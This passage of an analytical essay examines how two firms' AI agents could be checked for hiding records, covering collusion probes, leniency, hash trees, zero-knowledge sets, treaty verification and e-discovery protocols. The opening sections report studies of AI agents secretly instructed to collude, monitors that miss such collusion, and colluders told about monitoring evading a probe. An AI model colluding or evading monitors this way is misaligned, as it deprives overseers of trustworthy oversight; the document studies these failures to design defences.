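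Other monitors use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that published probes, which had seemed almost perfect at detecting collusion, mostly detect whether an agent has received an instruction to collude. In the main task, groups of three to eight agents discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted, and some agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option. The researchers added agents that received the same instructions and refused. One published type of probe scored a colluder above a refuser 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers' version of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

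The next table shows the share of collusion attempts that different monitors caught before the vote. Each monitor was set to raise a false alarm for 1% of the groups that were not colluding.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Published type of probe, retrained | 6% |
| Best language model judge reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose whether to collude, plus other innocent agents | 45% |
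| Probe trained to tell colluders from refusers and other innocent agents | 86% |

The reader of public positions did badly because in 57% of attempts, no colluder openly argued for the worse option before the vote. The probe's 86% is misleading too. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text the model processed, the probe scored colluders above refusers only 61% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before. If principals have told their agents to collude, reading the prompts would be simpler for the court.

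The 45% figure is closer to what a court would need, because that probe was trained partly on agents that had the same instructions and made their own decisions. Trained on those agents alone, it caught only 19% of attempts. Adding innocent agents with different instructions or no instructions raised the figure to 45%. But if 100 of every 10,000 certificates were collusive, the probe would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. When the researchers told agents about the monitoring and told colluders to avoid it, the detection rate of one version of the strongest probe fell from 87% to 55%. On examples of open collusion that nobody had instructed, the strongest probe did no better than chance.

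### Breaking the truce

Since monitors are unreliable, it is better to give the two sides reasons to expose each other. The bounty calculation assumed leniency, under which the first side to report escapes punishment for its own omissions. Without leniency, if Firm B exposed the memo, it would pay the penalty when Firm A retaliated, so the bounty would have to exceed 4 + P. That is always above the limit for staged exposures, so no bounty would work.

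Leniency can sometimes break a truce without a bounty. If Firm B reports first, it ends up at −4. If Firm A reports first, Firm B ends up at −4 − P. Firm B should therefore report if it thinks the chance that Firm A will otherwise do so is above

4 / (4 + P)

With a penalty of 12, that is 25%, and with a penalty of 36, it is 10%. A larger penalty makes each side more nervous about the other, which is the purpose of leniency in price-fixing cases. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how the truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the cartel €2.93 billion in 2016. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for AI agents that report collusion and hand over their logs. For certificates, the immunity would also have to protect the principal,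 because an agent loyal to Firm B will not report anything that gets Firm B punished.

Leniency depends on distrust, and two copies of the same model may have little reason to distrust each other. If Firm B's agent reasons that a copy of itself would stay silent, it can safely stay silent too. Using agents from different developers should make that prediction harder. It should also reduce shared blind spots, though it's uncertain by how much, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Using different developers doesn't stop two principals who both want the cash payments hidden, because they can give the same instruction to any two agents.

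Idowu and colleagues list staff rotation among the ways regulators keep overseers from growing too close to an industry. But replacing an AI agent with another copy of the same model does little more than clear its memory. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer could slightly modify an agent caught colluding and present it as new.

Another option is a third agent that earns money only by finding omissions. It has no secret of its own, so neither firm can retaliate against it, and even a small bounty could make the search worthwhile. It should also be fined for false accusations, or it will object to everything. If it earns 5 for a confirmed omission and loses 1 for a false accusation, it will object whenever it thinks its chance of being right is above one in six.

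The two firms might try to bribe the third agent's operator. If the agent exposed both secrets, the firms would lose 8 + 2P between them, and the operator would collect at most 2P in bounties, so the firms could outbid the court. The court can make bribery harder by choosing the operator after the firms have disclosed their records, keeping the operator's identity secret until it reports, and not assigning it to the same firms again. The agent would also need to see the excluded pools, or it would face the same problem as Firm B's agent.

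Limiting private contact between the agents helps if the agents themselves are arranging the collusion. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private channel and posted any collusive messages where the whole team could see them. Among pairs told to collude, this cut the average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the firms' directors can still agree privately to leave each other's secrets alone, and the two sides may reach a truce without any conversation.

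The order in which the firms raise objections may matter more. Idowu and colleagues note that competition authorities often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut the others without them noticing in time to respond. The two firms could submit sealed lists of objections. The court would open them together and accept no further objections. Firm A would have to submit its list before seeing Firm B's, so it could not use its objections to retaliate. Exposing the memo would then leave Firm B 6 better off whatever Firm A did, so the truce would collapse even without a bounty. It could survive only if the chance of another dispute were at least 60%. However, the court would have to ignore late evidence, and Firm A could still send the emails to the bank.

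These remedies do little about the cash payments. Firm A and Firm B aren't threatening each other over those records, so neither gains by reporting first unless the bounty covers what the tax authority would take from it. A third agent could find the records only if they were in one of the pools, and both firms have the same reason to keep them out.

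## Proving that the pool of records is whole

Cryptography partly solves the problem of firms leaving records out of their pools. Firm A can publish a short code that commits it to the contents of its pool on a given day, and later prove facts about those contents without revealing them. But the code does not prove that the pool was whole that day, so evidence of that has to come from outside the pool.

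### Fixing the contents

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. With a 256-bit code, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Firm A can therefore commit to the debt memo by publishing its hash. If it later shows Firm B the memo, Firm B can hash it again to confirm that nobody has altered the text. Firm A should add a long random number to the memo before hashing it. Otherwise Firm B could guess likely texts, such as a one-line note with different sums of money, and hash each guess until one matched.

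A hash tree does the same for many records at once. Suppose the pool holds only an invoice, some board minutes, an email and the debt memo. Firm A hashes each one with its own random number, which gives the codes H₁, H₂, H₃ and H₄. It then hashes the codes in pairs:

H₁₂ = hash(H₁, H₂)

H₃₄ = hash(H₃, H₄)

root = hash(H₁₂, H₃₄)

Firm A publishes only the root. To prove later that the memo was in the pool, it gives Firm B the memo, the memo's random number, H₃ and H₁₂. Firm B computes H₄ from the memo and its random number, then H₃₄ from H₃ and H₄, and finally the root from H₁₂ and H₃₄. If the result matches the published root, the memo was in the tree. Firm B learns nothing about the contents of the other three records. Doubling the number of records adds only one code to the proof, so a pool of 100,000 needs 17 codes, or 544 bytes.

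Once the root is public, Firm A cannot alter a record or add one written afterwards. It can still delete the memo, but H₄ stays in the tree. If anyone asks Firm A to produce the record behind H₄, it will have nothing that matches.

### Proving that a record is absent

Firm B may want to know whether the pool contains a particular record, such as invoice 103. Suppose the tree has four leaves, which hold invoices 101, 102, 104 and 105 in that order. Firm A shows Firm B invoices 102 and 104, along with the codes that connect them to the root and show that they are next to each other. If the leaves are in numerical order, invoice 103 cannot be in the tree.

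Ghosh, Ohrimenko and Tamassia (2014) point out in *Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* that this kind of proof reveals two records that nobody asked about. The proof's length also reveals roughly how many records the pool holds, and each leaf's position reveals its rank. The proof also works only if the leaves are in order. Firm A could put invoice 103 after invoice 105, and Firm B would see exactly the same proof.

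Bauer (2018), in *Proofs of Zero Knowledge*, avoids the ordering problem by letting a record's name determine its place. The hash of the name gives a path of left and right turns from the root to a single leaf. Invoice 103 can be stored only at the leaf its name leads to, so Firm A proves the invoice is absent by showing that this leaf is empty. With a 160-bit hash, the tree has 2¹⁶⁰ leaves, far too many to store. But nearly all are empty, and all empty branches of the same height have the same code. A computer therefore needs to store fewer than twice as many nodes as there are records, and a proof takes at most 6,400 bytes.

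Bauer's proofs still reveal something about the size of the pool, because Firm B can see where the empty branches begin. An earlier paper, *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003), describes a method that hides the size as well. A party commits to a set and can then prove whether any given name is in it without revealing anything else, not even an upper limit on the set's size.

Their method uses two kinds of commitment that look identical. Each node of the tree carries a number

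c = gᵐ × sʳ

where m is the value that Firm A commits to, r is random, and g is public. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) On a branch that leads to a record, Firm A sets s = hᵉ, where h is a second public number and e is a random exponent. It can then open c to only one value of m. On an empty branch it sets s = gᵉ, so that c = gᵐ⁺ᵉʳ. Since Firm A knows e, it can now open the same c to any other value m′ by giving

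r′ = r + (m − m′) / e

When Firm B asks about an absent name, Firm A creates a new path through the empty branch to an empty leaf and opens the commitment at the top of the branch to match that path. Every path has the same length, so Firm B cannot tell where the real records stop. To prove that a record is present, Firm A must also reveal e and show that s = hᵉ at each step. It cannot do that on an empty branch without knowing how g and h are related, which nobody has a practical way to compute. Firm A can therefore prove that a given name is present or that it is absent, but not both.

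*ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge sets to software bills of materials, the lists of components that regulators increasingly require suppliers to keep. In its example, a hospital is running a supplier's clinical software when news breaks of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common component. The hospital urgently needs to know whether the software is affected, but the supplier doesn't want to hand over the whole list, which would also help attackers. With a zero-knowledge set, the supplier can prove whether that component is on the list without revealing the rest.

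On a laptop, committing to 1,000 components took about 0.27 seconds and producing a proof took less than 0.01 seconds. The time to commit grew in proportion to the length of the list, so a pool of 100,000 records might take about half a minute to commit, which is fast enough that computing power is not the obstacle.

Even if the proofs give away no more than Firm A intends, the answers can. For example, anyone can look up which public software components depend on which others. Sorger and colleagues estimate that learning that one component is present reveals between 17 and 120 more, depending on the programming ecosystem, while learning that one is absent reveals about one. Similarly, a proof that a reply is in Firm A's pool would suggest that someone once sent the message it answers.

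Sorger and colleagues assume that the supplier's list is honest, though they acknowledge that suppliers have a motive to leave out vulnerable components. If a supplier leaves one out, the system will still produce a valid proof that the software doesn't contain it. Similarly, Denise Rossi could have left her lottery winnings off a committed list of her assets and then proved that the list didn't contain them.

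Firm B also has to ask for each record by name. Invoice numbers and email identifiers work well, but a request for "any memo about the debt" doesn't identify a specific record. Firm A could file such a memo under a misleading name and then prove that the pool contains nothing under the right one.

### Before the commitment

All of these proofs concern only the committed pool. They can show that a record was in it, that it held nothing under a given name, and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it held every record Firm A had. If a director shredded the memo the day before Firm A published the root, the tree is the same as if the director had never written it. The tree also does not show that the thirty messages on the sales director's private phone exist.

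The date of the commitment therefore matters more than the cryptography. If Firm A first commits after Firm B complains about the debt, Firm A already knows which records to remove. If the two firms had agreed to commit every night from the start of the joint venture, the director would have had to divert the memo on the day of writing it, perhaps years before anyone knew it would matter.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) suggest a similar series of commitments for states. The state signs each new commitment and includes a hash of the previous one, so it cannot replace an old commitment without breaking the chain.

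Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose committing to data even sooner. They designed a device that sits on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes through. An outside verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and must produce any part that the verifier later challenges. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of what the verifier receives, so the operator can check that only hashes are leaving.

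A company could hash messages at its mail server in much the same way, so that each one is in the tree before its author has second thoughts. This would not cover messages on a private phone, which never reach the server. Cankaya and colleagues face the same limit. They assume that someone physically monitors the building so that no data can bypass the device, and they leave undeclared data centres out of scope.

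### Proving that excluded records are irrelevant

Suppose the pool is whole and Firm A has committed to it. Firm A now wants to prove that none of the 99,050 excluded records is relevant, without showing those records.

If the relevance standard were a fixed program, such as a list of search terms or an AI model with agreed weights, Firm A could in principle prove that the program had marked every excluded record as irrelevant. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* lists existing zero-knowledge proofs for computations on private data, including running large language models. The proof would take a lot of computation for a large model and a large pool. "Relevant" would also mean only whatever the program marked as relevant. If the firms want it to mean what a competent judge would decide, the computation needs input from the judge.

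In October 2026 Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for every computation that consults an outside source of answers, such as a judge, a laboratory test or a database. Their proof uses a very large table filled at random with zeros and ones. A small version might have 20 columns and about a million rows. Each row represents a possible document, each column represents a question about it, and a zero means the judge's answer was favourable. Firm A claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and wants to prove it without revealing which row. About 37% of such tables have no all-zero row, so the claim could easily be false.

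A dishonest Firm A could pick any row, pretend that the judge gave 20 favourable answers about it, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. It would then send the same messages that an honest party would have sent if those answers had been real. Firm B can expose the lie only by asking the judge about that row, which requires knowing which row it is. Any procedure that reliably catches liars must therefore also lead Firm B to the secret row when Firm A is honest.

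The result holds even if Firm B can spend far longer on checking than the original computation took. It also holds under a weaker kind of privacy, in which Firm B may learn a good deal about the secret as long as it can't recover all of it. With a certificate, the secret is a whole excluded pool instead of one row, but Firm B's difficulty is much the same, since it can confirm the judge's opinion of a record only by showing the judge that record. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible judge. Real judgements of relevance are much less random than the table, so a private method may exist for some relevance standards.

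Chiesa and colleagues also show that the obstacle disappears if the judge signs each answer. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Suppose a retired judge reads each excluded record and signs a statement that it is irrelevant. Firm A keeps the records and the signatures to itself. It then gives Firm B a single zero-knowledge proof that, for every record x in the committed pool,

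x ∈ D₁, or Firm A holds a valid signature on (x, "not relevant")

Firm B can check this without consulting the judge, because verifying a signature is ordinary arithmetic. The firm learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the excluded records. The method needs only a secure hash function, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the review.

Firm A now has to trust the signer to keep quiet, because the signer sees everything in the excluded pool. Firm B has to trust it to sign only its genuine opinions and to guard its key, because anyone who stole the key could certify the debt memo as irrelevant. The signer could be a person or an AI reviewer running inside an enclave that signs its answers. In either case, Firm B gets proof that the signer considered every excluded record irrelevant, but the signer could be wrong.

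Firm A must also not be able to ask again when it dislikes an answer. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly clears a relevant record 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. If Firm A submits the memo once, it has a 5% chance of getting a signature. If it can submit the memo 50 times and keep the best answer, its chance is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A simple remedy is for the signer to rule only once on each leaf of the committed tree and to include the leaf's position in what it signs.

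### Traces outside the pool

A signer can judge only the records it receives. Bauer points out that if no information about a database entry exists anywhere else, nobody can detect the database's operator denying that the entry exists. To catch a missing record, Firm B needs a trace of it that Firm A does not control.

Web security relies on traces like this. When a browser connects to a site, it checks a web certificate, a file that vouches for the site's identity. The companies that issue web certificates sometimes give one to an impostor, so they enter the certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for fakes. The operator of a log signs a timestamped promise to add each new web certificate, usually within 24 hours. The promise generally travels inside the web certificate, so every browser that visits the site gets a copy. If the operator then leaves the entry out, thousands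 of strangers may have copies of the promise it broke.

A browser could expose the omission by publishing the promise, but that would reveal which site its user had visited. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) presents a zero-knowledge proof that avoids this. The browser proves that it holds a signed promise whose timestamp falls between those of two neighbouring entries in the log, without revealing the promise or either entry. The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes roughly five seconds to produce and three to check. It requires the log to be in chronological order, which outsiders can confirm because the log is public, but they could not confirm the order of Firm A's private pool.

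Companies rarely sign a receipt for each memo, but their records often leave weaker traces elsewhere, most obviously copies. Firm B can ask Firm A to prove that every email between the two firms is in the committed pool. This test would probably catch an accident, such as a mailbox that nobody collected, but not a deliberate removal, because Firm A knows that Firm B has those emails and will be careful to keep them. Copies from a bank, supplier or former accountant make a better test, because Firm A doesn't know which of them Firm B has obtained. Firm B should not reveal these copies until Firm A has published its root, or Firm A will add the records that it knows Firm B can name.

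Email replies can also reveal missing records, because they usually carry the identifier of the message they answer. Firm B's agent can collect these identifiers from the 950 disclosed records and ask about every message it has not received. If the message is in the pool, Firm A can disclose it or get a signed ruling that it is irrelevant. If Firm A proves that the message is not in the pool, the proof counts against Firm A, because the reply shows that the message once existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a policy of deleting old mail. A careful cheat could defeat this check by removing the whole conversation, including the replies.

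Gaps in serial numbers can also point to missing records. If invoices 102 and 104 are in the pool and 103 is not, someone may have removed it, or a clerk may have cancelled it. But removing the last invoice in a series leaves no gap, and a firm that controls its own numbering can close a gap by renumbering the remaining invoices. Cheque numbers are better evidence than invoice numbers because the bank has its own record of them.

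Third parties also keep logs that can reveal missing records without revealing their contents. If an email provider's log shows that the sales director sent 212 messages in April, and the pool contains none of them, Firm B knows that something is missing. Phone companies and couriers keep similar logs. The letter that exposed Rossi's lottery prize also came from outside, although it reached her former husband by luck.

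Traces like these are much better at exposing a large removal than a small one. Suppose each missing record has a 10% chance of leaving a trace that Firm B will find, and the chances are independent. If Firm A removes 50 records, the chance that it escapes notice is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

But if it removes only the memo, it escapes detection 90% of the time. Firm B's real odds are probably worse, since Firm A can remove the records that others are least likely to have seen.

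### How treaties look for what a state has not declared

Governments have similar difficulties with nuclear weapons. A state may leave sites off its list, or may be unwilling to provide a list at all. When Philippe and colleagues wrote, the United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear and missile sites. North Korea feared that if talks collapsed, it would have given its enemy a list of targets.

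Their solution is an escrow in which North Korea commits to the complete list at the start and reveals it one site at a time. They lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 squares. Each square has its own leaf in a hash tree, and the leaf commits either to a site's details or to the statement that nothing is there. North Korea would probably have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so almost every leaf would commit to "nothing", but nobody else could tell which ones. The tree's root is short enough that North Korea's diplomats could bring it to the first meeting on a slip of paper.

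As talks progressed, North Korea would open the leaves one by one, and inspectors would check each site against what North Korea had declared. A leaf can have layers, so that North Korea reveals the type of site first and the number of warheads there only before an inspection. Each side could also propose a hash function that it trusts, and a combination of the two would be secure if either one was.

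The escrow also helps expose undeclared sites. If American intelligence detects suspicious activity in a square, the United States names the square, and North Korea must prove what it committed to there. If it declared a site, the inspection can wait until its scheduled time. If it committed to "nothing", it must accept a special inspection. North Korea would know this before writing the list, so it has a reason to include everything. That reason is stronger the more likely it thinks the United States is to spot a hidden site.

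Two firms could copy this design. If Firm A had 200 employees, it could cover three years with a grid of 219,000 leaves, one for each employee on each day. Each leaf would commit to a list of that person's messages or to a statement that there were none. If a supplier then gave Firm B an email that the sales director had sent on 14 April, Firm B could identify the leaf that should list it. But Firm B has nothing like a satellite with which to check any leaf it chooses.

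Other nuclear proposals show how much checking completeness depends on outside observation. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) describes how a state could limit its deployed missiles and periodically show that some silos are empty. A public source of random numbers would help select the silos, and satellites would photograph them. This is promising because silos are large, fixed and hard to hide. Warheads are small and mobile, and Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, identify the completeness of a state's first declaration as a central challenge in limiting them. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a cryptographic "passport" to track each warhead confidentially, but a warhead that a state never registers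 would have no passport to check.

Proposed agreements on AI would limit how states use large numbers of specialised chips. A state could break such an agreement by running secret work in a declared data centre or by building a secret one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the first possibility in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They measured how much hidden computing a record of electricity use would fail to rule out, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, more than the machine's entire capacity, so the power record alone ruled out almost nothing. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the fraction fell to 0.059. Access to the declared site therefore greatly affects what a verifier can establish about it.

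Such access does not help find a secret site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. That effort covered only large facilities and used public sources, so a government could do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. If AI developers learn to do dangerous work with fewer chips, the hidden sites that matter will get smaller and harder to find. States might also try unusual locations, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty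 Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them from there. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this tracking works, inspectors need to search only for hidden chips that already existed when the agreement began.

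The same reasoning favours hashing a firm's messages at the mail server, since Firm B would then have to worry mainly about older records. But records are harder to track at their source than chips, because anyone with a pen or a phone can create one, while chips come from a handful of factories.

Baker and colleagues rely partly on people to find what a state has hidden. Three of their six layers of verification use devices in or around the chips, and the other three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those people are. A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and a power supply, which gives many people something to report, but a director may be able to hide a memo they wrote without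 anyone's help.

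## Letting a neutral intermediary see everything

Even if Firm A's pool is complete, Firm B has no right to read most of the 99,050 records that Firm A excluded. A neutral intermediary could read them instead and pass on only what the rules require. A retired judge who ruled on every record would need both firms' complete trust. The protocol in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* requires much less trust in the intermediary. The two sides decide which records are relevant, and the intermediary only does calculations on their decisions, so a fairly simple program could do the job.

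### The critical points protocol

The protocol assumes that a linear rule separates the relevant records from the irrelevant ones. A program first turns each record into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears. A linear rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and marks the record as relevant if the total is above a cutoff. Nobody needs to know the weights and cutoff in advance, but some choice of them must classify every record correctly.

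The protocol then has six steps:

1. Firm A sends the intermediary its whole pool, S, and identifies the set P of records that it says are relevant.
2. The intermediary checks whether any linear rule separates P from the other records. If none does, Firm A's report must be wrong, and the intermediary sends Firm B the whole pool.
3. Otherwise, the intermediary works out which of the other records are critical, and sends them to Firm B along with P.
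4. Firm B labels each of these records as relevant or irrelevant and returns the labels.
5. The intermediary compares the two sides' labels, and a court settles any disagreement.
6. The intermediary sends Firm B every record that could still be relevant, given the labels that are now settled.

The last step uses what the paper calls the leak operator. Let P be the set of confirmed relevant records and N the set of confirmed irrelevant ones. A rule fits if it marks all of P as relevant and all of N as irrelevant. Leak(P, N) contains the records in N, which Firm B has already seen, and every record in S that at least one fitting rule marks as relevant.

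A record is critical if Firm A says it is irrelevant but the labels of all the other records would not prove it. Formally, x is critical if it is outside P and

x ∈ Leak(P, S \ P \ {x})

where S \ P \ {x} is the set of all the other records that Firm A says are irrelevant.

Suppose Firm A has ten records scored from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or higher are relevant. The table shows what happens under four reports.

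| Records Firm A reports as relevant | Records Firm B labels | Records Firm B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 (honest) | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 8 to 10 (hides 7) | 7 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 7, 9 and 10 (hides 8) | None, because no rule fits | 1 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 (adds 6) | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

If Firm A is honest, record 6 is critical, because a cutoff between 5 and 6 would fit all the other labels. Once Firm B confirms that record 6 is irrelevant, no rule that fits the labels can mark a lower record as relevant, so records 1 to 5 stay private.

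If Firm A hides record 7, that record becomes the critical one, so the intermediary sends it to Firm B, which labels it relevant. Firm B has now confirmed four relevant records and no irrelevant ones. A cutoff below 1 would fit those labels, so any of the other six records might be relevant, and the intermediary releases all ten. Firm A fails to hide record 7 and also exposes five records that would have stayed private if it had been honest.

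The general proof follows the same lines. Each confirmed relevant record rules out some linear rules, so reporting too few relevant records can only make the final release larger. The release always includes the records that are critical under the true labels. After an honest report, Firm B receives only the relevant records and those critical ones, so no other report can leave Firm A with more privacy.

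The penalty for hiding a record is therefore a loss of privacy, and nobody has to prove intent to impose it. This penalty deters Firm A only if Firm A values the privacy of its other records. But even if it doesn't, it gains nothing by hiding record 7, because Firm B receives that record either way.

A protocol that always delivers every relevant record cannot release fewer irrelevant ones. If Firm B never saw record 6, it would see the same things whether or not that record was relevant.

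Real documents have many more features than a single score, which can produce many more critical records. In *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (2024), Dong, Hartline and colleagues simulated data with 100 features and found that about 7% of the irrelevant records were critical. At that rate, Firm A would have to show Firm B nearly 7,000 of its 99,000 irrelevant records. If there are as many independent features as records, some linear rule fits any set of labels, so every irrelevant record is critical and Firm B receives the whole pool.

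### When no rule fits perfectly

The protocol requires a complete pool of documents, a court to settle disputed labels, and a linear rule that fits the labels perfectly. A perfect fit is unrealistic for ordinary documents, and people make mistakes when they label them. Under the original protocol, one honest mistake could make the labels impossible to separate and send Firm B every document in the pool.

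Dong and colleagues designed a version that tolerates such errors. It builds on continuous active learning, a common method of document review. A program trains a linear rule on the documents labelled so far, picks the highest-scoring batch for people to label next, and repeats. In the new protocol, the intermediary runs this program and Firm A labels each batch. The intermediary finds the cutoff score that best fits Firm A's labels and sends Firm B every record that scores above it or that Firm A labelled relevant.

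It then works down through the remaining records from the highest score to the lowest, and sends the i-th one to Firm B with probability

min(1, c/i), where c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ)

Here e is the number of Firm A's labels that the cutoff gets wrong, k is the tolerance for further errors, and δ is the acceptable chance that the check fails. If Firm B finds a relevant record among these and the court agrees, the intermediary sends Firm B the whole batch.

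The experiments used k = 1 and δ = 0.01. If the cutoff fits Firm A's labels perfectly, c is about 9.2. With 950 records below the cutoff, Firm B would always see the first nine, and about 51 on average. But if the cutoff gets ten labels wrong, c rises to about 101 and the average to about 330. An honest Firm A therefore loses much more privacy if its records are hard to classify.

The protocol also guarantees less than full recall. If a batch contains 100 relevant records and the best possible cutoff makes ten errors, then with k = 1 it guarantees recall of at least 90%, with a probability of at least 99%. Firm A could hide records within that margin.

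It could hide unusual records most safely. If the debt memo is worded so differently from other relevant records that it ranks 900th below the cutoff, Firm B has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. With an even lower score, the memo might never enter a batch. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a party may be able to hide outliers like this.

The protocol was tested on a public collection of 723,537 company documents, using two requests, one with 2,154 relevant documents and the other with 8,734. The program picked 1,000 documents in each of up to 30 rounds. In the baseline, the intermediary showed the requesting party every document the program picked. The version described above had the same recall as the baseline and revealed up to 50% fewer irrelevant documents. A looser version, in which the holder reports only a cutoff, had recall at most 10% lower than the baseline and revealed up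 to 75% fewer irrelevant documents.

However, these experiments assumed an honest holder, so they measure how much privacy the protocol can preserve, but not how often it would catch Firm A hiding something. The mathematical guarantees cover only a single batch ranked by a single score, and Dong and colleagues have no guarantee for the complete search.

### How a party can bias the search

*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) identifies six ways automated review can go wrong, by accident or design. The paper adds that intent is nearly impossible to establish, because honest mistakes can produce most of the same problems.

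| Source of bias | How a party could exploit it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Choose examples that teach the software to ignore a type of record | Pick examples at random |
| The records | Add misspellings, or use outdated software to read scanned pages | Use software that copes with misspellings |
| Combined requests | Train one model on two topics, so that the larger drowns out the smaller | Test each request separately |
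| Stopping point | Stop before the software reaches an unusual group of records | Measure results in several groups |
| Accuracy figures | Report an overall figure that hides a badly searched group | Require figures for specified groups |
| Private test data | Use documents from old cases to learn what each program misses | Test on a public collection |

Their main example comes from a patent dispute between the chip makers Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in an industry group that set video standards. The trial revealed that the company had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list, and later searches found thousands of other relevant documents. Qualcomm had not used automated review, but Guha and colleagues show how a party using it could have hidden the same emails by including messages from other mailing lists among the examples of irrelevant documents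 used to train the software. The software might then learn to ignore mailing lists altogether.

An overall recall figure can hide a gap like this. In a collection of review protocols that Guha and colleagues maintain online, one dispute concerns 3.8 million documents that Apple produced in a case involving Epic Games. About 2.2 million were versions of a single automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could pass a recall test of 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The arithmetic is right if Apple had found all the automatic emails:

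3.8 / (2.2 + 1.6/0.57) ≈ 76%

The final order excluded from the test any document that made up more than 2% of the collection.

The intermediary in Dong and colleagues' protocol removes some of these opportunities, because Firm A no longer trains the software or decides when it stops. But the first batch comes from a keyword search, so somebody still has to choose the keywords. Firm A can also make the memo harder to find before handing it over, perhaps by scanning it badly.

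Even a neutral search can miss records that don't resemble the rest. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in criminal cases, where American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence. Emails about a crime may share names, dates and code words, while the evidence for an alibi may have nothing in common with them. In simulations, for some arrangements of the evidence, separate searches for evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence worked better than a single search for both. A single search could find all the evidence of guilt and stop before it reached the evidence of innocence.

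The data was artificial, and the researchers do not estimate how often this happens in practice. Still, it is a good reason for the intermediary to search separately for concealed debts instead of treating them as a small part of "records about the joint venture."

### Running the protocol in both directions

For a joint certificate, the intermediary has to run the protocol twice, once on each firm's pool. This should encourage both sides to agree on reasonable checks, because whatever Firm A demands of Firm B will also apply to Firm A. Guha and colleagues make a similar point about a lawsuit between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, in which both had to disclose documents.

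The intermediary can also collect both pools and both reports before it releases anything, so neither firm has to go first. This gives the firms much of the benefit of conditional disclosure without requiring their agents to read each other's code. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes an exchange in which the parties deal directly and call in a trusted third party only if one of them has sent its share and received nothing back. That would not work well here because Firm B might not notice if it received only 950 of 1,000 records, though it would complain if it received none.

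Running the protocol twice also lets the firms trade favours. In the ten-record example, suppose Firm A reports only record 10 as relevant. Record 9 is now critical, and Firm B should label it relevant. If Firm B instead labels it irrelevant in return for similar leniency towards its own pool, the two sides' labels agree and the protocol ends. The intermediary never releases records 7 and 8, and has no way to tell that they matter.

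An honest mistake about record 9 would have the same effect. The protocol needs few labels from Firm B, but each can determine whether many other records are disclosed. One remedy is to have an independent reviewer label the critical records as well, which would be affordable if there were few of them.

### Who could be the intermediary

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* suggests the court system or the companies that already store a firm's email as the intermediary. An email provider would have Firm A's messages, but not its paper files or the data on its sales director's private phone. Firm A is also the provider's customer, so Firm B might doubt the provider's neutrality.

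Any person or company that holds both pools could leak them, take a bribe or be burgled. A program running in an enclave would reduce these risks. The enclave encrypts the program's data in memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

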